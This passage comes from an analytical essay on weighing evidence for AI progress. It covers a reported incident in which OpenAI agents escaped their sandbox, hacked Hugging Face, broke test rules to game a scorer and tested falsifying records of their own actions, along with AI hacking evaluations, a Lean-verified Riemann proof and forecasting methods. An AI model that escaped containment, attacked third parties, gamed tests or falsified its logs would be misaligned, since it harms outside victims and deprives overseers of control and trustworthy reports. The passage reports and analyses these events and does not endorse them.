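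This error does not look like exaggeration, because OpenAI had described its findings as preliminary and the corrected account is more disturbing than the original. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents also made small tests of falsifying the records of their own actions.

The first description of the incident also left out a good deal, including the accounts on other services and the message boards that had existed since May. Even before these came to light, critics objected to how OpenAI had framed its announcement. The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) quotes Timnit Gebru, who directs an AI research institute, calling the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She objected that it presented the attacker and the victim as partners, when people would normally expect someone who broke into a company's computers to face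 prison. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared OpenAI to a chemical company that admired the strength of a product that had leaked into the neighbourhood.

Gebru and Thickstun appear to disagree about whether OpenAI made too little or too much of the event, but both can be right, because OpenAI could exaggerate how remarkable its models were and still play down its own responsibility. Its first statement stressed "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which is unusually flattering language for an admission that it had attacked another company. Its more balanced August post described the missed warnings and predicted that other companies' models, including open ones, would soon have similar abilities, which would be an unusual claim to make in an advertisement.

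Headlines caused some of the confusion by saying that the AI had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected the word in an interview the day after OpenAI's announcement (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). In his view, the agent had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. The later reports partly support him, since the attack grew out of attempts to pass the test. But the agents knowingly broke the test's rules, and some set their own tasks aside to help the group.

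### Poor containment or advanced intelligence

In *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness" rather than a new ability. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security researchers found the attack noisy and its techniques old, and thought somebody should have stopped it. One of them, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University, said it "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open".

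OpenAI's own report supports the charge of poor containment. The company discovered its agents' part in the attack only a week after it ended, and admitted that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. Forlini judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate. The agents' escape from the sandbox is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it would have been under close monitoring.

But an attack can require skill even when the defence is poor. Shea-Blymyer's remark about the front door referred to accounts on other services. To get into Hugging Face itself, the agents combined several flaws that its developers had not known about. Manoj Menon, who runs an advisory firm in Singapore, said in Hindustan Times' *When the genie escaped the AI cage* that the ability to break into systems was already well documented. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, however, described the attack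 as nation-state level, which is hard to reconcile with how noisy it was.

The number of agents makes it harder to judge how clever each one was. If each agent had only a 0.5% chance of finding a particular flaw, 700 agents searching independently would have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. The real agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, so they were not independent, and the reviewers thought this collaboration let them achieve things that no single agent could have. A company that can run hundreds of agents does have their combined ability, but much of that ability may come from scale and persistence.

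The agents also made a basic mistake about how they were scored. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had found their answers, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. They had read about a different version online and spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's version did not have. They also got in one another's way, and one agent complained on the message board that another's constant activity was blocking its work. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can break into real companies, but it shows little about whether they are close to surpassing people in virtually all domains.

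### Who benefited

Menon doubted that anyone would stage such an event for publicity, because it leads to police inquiries, angers a business partner and gives rivals free advertising. Some trouble did follow. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that safety experts said OpenAI might have crossed red lines in its own risk policy. OpenAI locked away the main model and delayed training runs. Within days, members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the government order AI companies to slow or shut down a model in an emergency.

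Hindustan Times argued that alarming stories help OpenAI by encouraging rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. A bill aimed at major AI companies fits that theory poorly. The publicity did harm, but OpenAI may not have expected it to, and a company can gain prestige with investors while losing politicians' trust.

OpenAI also could not easily have stayed silent. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police, so investigators might have traced it to OpenAI. Both an honest company and one that cared only about its image would have come forward in that position, so the disclosure is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives.

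How a company handles an incident that outsiders don't yet know about is a better test of whether it advertises danger. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reports that OpenAI kept quiet about another case of its agents misbehaving. A company that treated every sign of danger as good publicity would have announced this at once. The delay fits ordinary reputation management better, although a company managing its reputation could still use dramatic language once a story is public.

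### Mythos Preview and the espionage report

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at finding security flaws for a general release. OpenAI had made a similar decision about GPT-2, and critics again suspected marketing. But this time a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, could test the model. It reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking challenges. The model was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours.

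Mythos Preview completed that attack in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. Even so, the institute's results confirmed that Anthropic had a model with unusual abilities. Willison (2026) describes a further check, in which Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a university-led benchmark that AI companies helped to run.

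Critics also questioned how special those abilities were. The security company AISLE gave much smaller and cheaper models the pieces of code containing some of the best-known flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and those models recognised many of the flaws. This shows that cheap models can be useful in security work. But AISLE had told them where to look, and searching an entire program for an unknown flaw is much harder. After the Hugging Face incident, Marcus wrote that Mythos was "no fluke".

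Anthropic's espionage report of November 2025 was much harder to check. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases, and that AI had done 80–90% of the work. The report did not name the victims. Security researchers such as Kevin Beaumont complained that it lacked the technical traces companies normally publish after an attack to help others search their own systems for the same intruder.

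Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect the victims and its sources, but outsiders had to take its word for how much the AI had done. It soon had to correct the report's striking claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anthropic had also admitted that Claude sometimes invented login details or overstated what it had found, which a simple advertisement would not include.

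The Hugging Face incident made Anthropic's account more plausible by showing that AI agents could carry out most of an attack themselves. But those agents used newer models, so the incident cannot confirm what Claude did in 2025. To check that, an outsider would need Anthropic's logs, or a victim would have to compare its own records with Anthropic's account.

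## Mathematical claims that outsiders could check

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without a company's logs, and they can expose a false claim about one within days. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are among the hundreds of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site described a problem as open if he did not personally know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post.

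Finding a forgotten paper can save mathematicians a lot of work, but it is a different skill from solving the problem. The mistake was in thinking the proofs were new, so checking them would not have exposed it. Only somebody who knew the literature, or knew what "open" meant on Bloom's site, could point it out.

### What Lean can check

With a famous unsolved problem, the usual doubt is instead that the argument is new but wrong. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because no researcher can personally check everything others have proved. Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, reduces the need for trust. Mathematicians write a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. Mathematicians can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions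 and theorems that the kernel has already verified.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a user has to show that 2a + 2b is twice some whole number. The kernel accepts the proof if the user offers a + b and rejects it if the user offers a + b + 1, whether the user is a professor or a language model.

If the kernel works correctly, an accepted proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author says it means. When Logan (2025) posted a supposed Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to the Lean community's chat, the mathematician David Loeffler replied that the final line stated a claim without proving it, and that the claim was not the Riemann Hypothesis. The kernel also cannot check whether a theorem is new or whether anyone understands the proof.

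### Alpöge's release

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to all complex numbers except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers never stray far from their expected pattern. The standard formula estimates that there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for instance, and the hypothesis implies that this estimate is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

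On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist employed by Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He released Lean code but no paper. The code has 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure many newspapers repeated. Three days later Alpöge said this had been a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

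Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before. Mint (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof late on 15 November and asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it so close to the stock market debut. According to Hindustan Times, he called the timing "horrible" in his note, said there had been "a constraint to respect" and denied the cynical interpretation. He did not say what the constraint was. Securities rules limit what a company can say around a share sale, which would explain a delay, and a company trying to inflate its offering price would have wanted the news out before the sale. But good news can also raise the price of shares that are already trading, so the date does not rule out a commercial motive, though outsiders could check the proof without trusting him.

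The argument adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a similar problem in a simpler setting. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so (x − 3)² has two zeros at 3. If someone can construct one with m zeros at each of N points, then N × m cannot exceed d, so N is at most d/m. The method is hard to adapt because whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive substitute, a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a conflict between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. As a much simpler example, a positive number divisible by 1,024 cannot be smaller than 1,024.

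### Four criteria

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions to ask about any proof checked in Lean (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in a joint statement on 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Criterion | What could go wrong | How the communities tested it |
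|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann Hypothesis | The code proves an easier statement with the same name | The proof uses Mathlib's own definition, which experts had already examined |
| The code compiles | Files are missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement | The author has quietly redefined a term | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
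| The proof is valid | The proof exploits a bug in Lean | Several independently written checkers examined the exported proof |

The definition in Mathlib is short enough to read. It states that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The last criterion needed the most care. Lean has had bugs before, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes, and AI models have repeatedly found ways to exploit faulty tests. Nobody could have found such a trick by reading 17 million lines. The defence is to use several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes set theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem some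 such assumption is unavoidable. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks at MIT as they finished. By the evening of 20 November, all the files had compiled without errors, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checker nanoda had accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three. Five files exceeded the step limit of another checker, lean4lean, but passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one of the constructions in the proof.

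Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only to start the checkers and report on them. Anyone concerned that Anthropic's agent helped check the company's own work can repeat the test without Claude, because Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions. Running con-leche requires a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

The joint statement expressed "full confidence" in the proof before all the runs had finished. According to Maier, two versions of Lean's kernel were still checking the exported proof on the morning of 22 November, as was the final stage of Comparator, the official tool that combines these tests. Buzzard had said he was waiting for Comparator. By then Lean's kernel had accepted every file separately and four other checkers had accepted the whole proof, so the remaining runs were an extra precaution.

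A second proof, written by a human, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Torres reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, and that within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Readers can find a fatal error in a prose proof quickly, but it can take them months to become confident that there is none. Experts became confident in Alpöge's code in a day, although no human had read it through.

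### A shorter proof and attempts to explain it

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, which wrote all the code, released a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Both prove the same five theorems as the original: the Riemann Hypothesis and four generalised statements about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Volunteers had removed only about 8% of the original by deleting unused code, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long argument, simplified it across the boundaries between files, and then packed it up again. Some parts needed new arguments.

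The short version made the unfinished runs much less important. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the full Comparator test accepted the short version on 26 November after five hours, with all six kernels in agreement. Sutherland got the same result on two machines. Since the theorems in the two versions are identical, the Riemann Hypothesis would now be proved even if someone found a fault in the original files.

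Explaining the proof is taking longer. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to 13 further hypotheses without proving any of them outright. Two other projects have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz reported in early December that AI had done much of the writing and that no independent person had fully reviewed either account. A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform to turn the whole proof into an ordinary article, which srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* describes as the first of its kind. Mathematicians can study these texts, but an AI-written explanation can be wrong even when the theorem is right, because Lean has checked only the code.

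The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". The institute offers $1 million for a solution, but it wants "rigorous human understanding" as well as a correct proof, and expects that understanding to be hard to reach. Its rules also require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules predate AI and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

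Some mathematicians doubt that such a proof counts as mathematics at all. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who compared it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. Her view of what mathematics is for is reasonable, but the dispute about superintelligence is over what machines can do, and such a proof still counts as evidence of that.

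### How much Claude did

The checks established that the Riemann Hypothesis is a theorem, but they could not show who found the proof, because Lean's kernel has no information about that. Alpöge says that he chose the problem, proposed combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler case, and steered the work towards the right setting. He says that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, which makes it more believable that he did not devise them. But he works for the company that sells Claude, and nobody outside the company can check his account without the records of his conversations. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University quoted by Gulf News, thought the exchange he described showed AI working "more like a tool".

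Outsiders cannot repeat the discovery because Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, and a later model could have learned the proof now that it is public. A fairer test would be to give the same model to number theorists at several universities, with a list of open problems chosen by someone else.

Unlike a demonstration video, a proof is just as valid if a thousand attempts failed before it, but the number of failures would show how often to expect such a success. At least one earlier attempt failed. In August Anthropic reported that Claude could not resolve the Riemann Hypothesis when asked, but had improved a related result as an unintended by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* commented that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. That was a fair description of the August result, and the problem was solved three months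 later.

### OpenAI's proofs

In September OpenAI had claimed to have solved a different Millennium Prize problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, for example because its speed becomes infinite. OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, so a correct proof would answer it as written, but it would not settle what happens without one. Gulf News reported in November that the proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but that they had not yet fully vetted it. That is much weaker than the endorsement Alpöge's proof received within a day.

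There was also a dispute over credit. Alpöge had been working on related equations with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the two published their own results, which showed that a smooth outside force can make solutions of some fluid equations break down. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times. A formal proof cannot settle this kind of dispute, so investigators would need dated drafts, messages and the AI systems' records.

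On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the unreleased model that had produced its Navier–Stokes proof. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. If, say, 300 of the manuscripts had no formal check and 95% of those were right, 15 would be wrong, and readers would not know which. Where there is a Lean proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the title. A correct result may also already be in the literature, as happened in the Erdős episode.

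The collection provides better evidence of how much AI can do alone than Alpöge's proof does. Torres cites a report in Quanta Magazine that counted 377 results in OpenAI's October release, most of them from a single prompt, and contrasted them with Alpöge's months of expert guidance. OpenAI would have to publish how many problems the model tried, including those it failed to solve, before outsiders could calculate a success rate.

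### What sceptics can still say

Many sceptics have argued that language models only recombine what people already know. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* offers some support for this as a description of that proof. He reports that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. He also used software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns that the sorting was automatic.

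But the argument was usually meant to show that models could not make major discoveries, and in that form it has failed. Recombining known ideas was enough to solve a problem that had been open for 167 years. Zador recounts that in October Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said on a podcast that the Riemann Hypothesis was beyond current AI and predicted that people and AI together might make progress on it around 2050. In March Tao had thought a solution would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. The actual solution now looks close to the second of these.

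The proof also shows that LeCun's argument about compounding errors hardly applies when a verifier catches the mistakes. If each of the 819,000 theorems and lemmas had a 0.1% chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance that all of them were right would be about one in 10³⁵⁶. But the kernel rejects faulty steps, so Claude could make any number of mistakes along the way. Memorisation cannot explain the result, because there was no known proof to memorise. Marcus can fairly point out that a neural network working with a symbolic proof checker is the kind of hybrid he has long recommended.

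Doubts about whether AI can set research direction are harder to dismiss. A human expert chose the problem and saw which simpler case to imitate, so the proof is weak evidence that Claude can decide what is worth working on. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that producing mathematics may stop being the bottleneck for mathematicians. If so, judgement about which theorems matter, which no proof-checking kernel can verify, will become more valuable.

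Other fields lack a verifier as good as Lean, which Chen and colleagues ranked highest. Biologists have to run trials that can take years to find out whether an AI-designed drug works, and economists may never get to repeat a policy under the same conditions. For the same reason, Anthropic's enzyme discovery needed laboratory work as well as a database search.

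## How a forecaster can weigh scepticism against the trends

Lean can show that a proof is valid, but no program can check a forecast of superintelligence. A forecaster has to combine arguments that may be flawed with evidence that fits several explanations. One way to do this takes five steps:

1. State the event, the date and any conditions, so that somebody can later tell whether the forecast was right.
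2. Weight each argument by the chance that it is sound.
3. Change the forecast according to how well new evidence separates the possibilities.
4. Divide the forecast into stages, and apply each piece of evidence only to the stage it bears on.
5. Compare the result with other people's forecasts and with their past accuracy.

The probabilities in the worked examples are illustrations, not estimates, unless a source is named.

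### The chance that an argument is sound

An argument that something is impossible may itself be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

P(X | A) is the probability of the event if the argument is sound, and P(X | ¬A) is its probability if the argument is unsound. If a sound argument would make superintelligence impossible, P(X | A) is zero. Suppose a forecaster gives such an argument a 10% chance of being sound, and puts the probability of superintelligence by 2040 at 40% if it is unsound. The forecast is then 0 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. To bring it below 1%, the forecaster would have to be more than 97.5% sure that the argument is sound.

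Ord and colleagues estimate P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, by asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it fits the case, and whether the calculations are right. In van Rooij's proof that human-like AI is infeasible to learn, the theory of computational difficulty is well established and the steps may all be correct. The model is doubtful because it allows the training data to come from almost any source. If the three probabilities are 95%, 10% and 98%, the argument has about a 9% chance of being sound.

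Even technical arguments that look sound deserve some doubt. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction.

A second argument lowers the forecast further only if it could be right when the first is wrong. Two independent arguments, each with a 10% chance of being sound, would reduce a 40% forecast to 32.4%. But Lucas's argument and Penrose's main one both depend on a person knowing that a formal system is consistent, so a forecaster who doubts that people can know this should not count them separately. An argument against present methods leaves other methods open. If such an argument, when sound, would lower the probability to 15% rather than zero, a 10% chance that it is sound lowers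 the 40% forecast only to 37.5%.

The formula also applies to confident predictions that AI will advance quickly. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a model of when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With settings chosen by Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 70% chance of one arriving by January 2030. He thought this too confident and lowered it to 60%. Someone who trusted the model 80%, and would say 20% without it, would also get 60%: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

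### How much a demonstration should count

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A forecaster updates by multiplying the odds by this ratio. Suppose the odds are even that a company has solved a famous problem. If a company with a real solution would announce it 90% of the time, and a company with a flawed one would announce it 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5. The announcement raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. An independent checker then accepts the solution. If the checker accepts 95% of correct solutions and 1% of flawed ones, the ratio is 95, and the odds become 142.5 to 1, or more than 99%.

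Five announcements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability from 50% to 88% only if they were independent. If the company misread its own test, it will repeat the mistake in the press release, the interview and the chief executive's speech. Once the first announcement is known, the others are almost as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, so their ratios are close to 1. Likewise, ten critics who repeat one argument add little more than one critic would.

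Agreement between forecasting methods can mislead in the same way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was struck in August that three methods gave him almost the same date for an Automated Coder. The methods extrapolate from different data (time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers), but Kokotajlo supplied guesses for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

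METR's assessment of Anthropic is stronger evidence than an announcement but weaker than the checks on the Riemann proof. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. But Anthropic supplied the data, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. METR did conclude that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which counts against the idea that the company was exaggerating.

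How far such a report should move a forecast depends on what the forecaster believed before. METR's figures imply that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that even the most aggressive version of their model, made less than three months earlier, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Suppose a forecaster starts at 4% and thinks METR's findings are ten times as probable if the speed-up is real as they are if it isn't. The forecaster's estimate would rise to 29%, so a measurement error would still be more likely.

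Lifland and colleagues were right not to reason only from the model, because it might be wrong. If they had trusted it 80% and would otherwise have given the speed-up a 30% chance, they would have started at about 9%, and METR's report would have raised that to 50%. They moved further, forecasting mostly as if METR's central estimate were correct, although METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

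A jump in capability can also have several causes. When Anthropic's scores rose sharply in the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed four possible explanations: Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, it had used unusually large amounts of compute, its models had learned general skills for long tasks, or AI had made its researchers much faster. A forecaster would expect the jump under any of the four, so could not tell from it which was right. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. If the four were equally probable at first, removing one would raise each of the others from 25% to 33%.

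The ratio also has to be for the right claim. Independent checkers made it nearly certain that the Riemann proof is valid, but not that superintelligence will arrive by 2040. To update a forecast for 2040, a forecaster has to compare how probable such a proof was if superintelligence arrives by then with how probable it was if it doesn't. If the proof was twice as probable in the first case, a forecast of 20% should rise to 33%.

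### A forecast in stages

Dividing the forecast into stages requires people to say which stage a sign of progress supports. Otherwise they often treat any progress as evidence for superintelligence. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier stages have happened, and the final date is 2040.

| Stage | Probability | Evidence that bears on it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present trends continue | 70% | Time horizons, capability indexes, supply of chips and power | A ceiling may be invisible until progress is close to it |
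| AI automates AI research | 60% | Success on real research tasks, share of research that AI leads | AI may remain poor at choosing problems |
| Improvement accelerates | 50% | Estimates of the returns to research, METR's assessment | Experiments need compute that better software cannot supply |
| Superintelligence follows | 50% | Performance in fields without a verifier | Skill at AI research may not carry over to other fields |

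Multiplying the four probabilities gives 10.5%. This leaves out slower routes, since automated research might produce superintelligence by 2040 even if improvement never accelerates. If the chance of that is 10%, it adds 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.1%, for a total of 12.6%. The chance that a new method succeeds after language models have stalled would add a little more.

Suppose a forecaster decides that METR's assessment has a likelihood ratio of 3 for the third stage, acceleration. The probability of that stage rises from 50% to 75%, and the total from 12.6% to 16.8%. Applying the same ratio directly to the total would have raised it to 30%, as if METR had also shown that an AI researcher's skills extend to medicine and politics. Similarly, the acceleration that Epoch AI found is mainly evidence about the first stage, because reasoning models could have caused it without AI doing any of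 the research.

Dividing a forecast into stages can also mislead, because a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by adding more stages. Ten stages with an 80% chance each give a total of only 11%. The probability of each stage should assume that the earlier ones have happened. If AI has already automated research, for instance, many of today's doubts about its judgement must have been wrong. An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake by treating the whole sequence as one smooth trend that needs only one probability.

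### How past forecasts turned out

Comparing track records requires predictions that specified a date and have since come true or failed. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and those of several groups against 18 months of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) published results from a tournament it held in 2022.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
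|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and domain experts, 2022 | 2.3% and 8.6% chances of gold-level AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad | It happened in July 2025 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematical problem in about 2054 | AI helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | They reached $100 billion by July |
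| Elon Musk | AGI by 2025 | It did not happen |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Anthropic put the share of its own code at over 80% in May 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading an executive's "six months" as six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code roughly fits this rule, though he had not limited it to his own company. Musk's forecasts fit it less well. According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), he moved his date for AGI from 2025 to 2026 and then said in January that it would come by the end of the year.

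Executives' descriptions of the present can be as unreliable as their predictions. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, as saying in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Four months later, Anthropic itself gave a lower figure.

Marcus has a mixed record. In 2024 he offered Musk a $1 million bet that AI would not surpass every human by the end of 2025, and he would have won. But according to Todd, when Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical progress that AI has since made, Marcus dismissed the prediction as "pure fantasy". Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, is still open. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten expert-level tasks by the end of 2027. In July Marcus counted no more than two that it could do, though this was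 before the Riemann proof. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so the bet was attractive to Marcus if he thought he had more than a 9% chance of winning, and a win would therefore not show that confident scepticism had been justified.

In *AI 2027*, the most detailed forecast on the optimistic side, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and surpasses people during 2027. They called 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Observer reports that in February 2026 they judged progress to have been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. In August the AI Futures Project raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on how one combines the measures. By November it estimated that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

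The people who made these predictions also graded them, and some of the change between February and August came from the grading. The group dropped several older predictions from the second assessment, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. It also listed clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as the scenario predicted it would by mid-2026, and public interest in AI had not grown as expected. On the other hand, the scenario had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

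A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes 20 independent predictions, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is about 1%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, describes a trade-off in which vague statements are more likely to be true but less useful. It is therefore fairer to grade the pace a scenario predicts than to count its errors, provided the graders choose the measures beforehand.

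Lists of failed predictions are misleading when someone picks the failures afterwards. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave each of 172 events a 2.3% chance should expect about four to happen, and a critic could quote those four and ignore the rest. Musk and Marcus also make far more public predictions than most people, which gives their opponents more to choose from. A fairer comparison would score every forecast on a fixed list.

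Most of the benchmark forecasts were wrong in the same direction, which suggests a real bias. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. He reports that the score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September, although Epoch AI corrected the test in between. But these errors are not independent, because one shared mistake could produce a dozen bad forecasts. Todd explains that many forecasters, including himself, had doubted that the faster progress since 2024 would continue.

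Some cautious forecasts have also held up. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores may therefore still be right that AI will change work slowly, and their errors on test scores are weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

### What forecasters expect now

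Forecasters give very different dates, but they are also answering different questions.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI that outperforms a top-tenth professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
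| Metaculus users, July 2026 | An AI that passes a long Turing test and demanding exams, and can assemble a model car | Median October 2032 | None |
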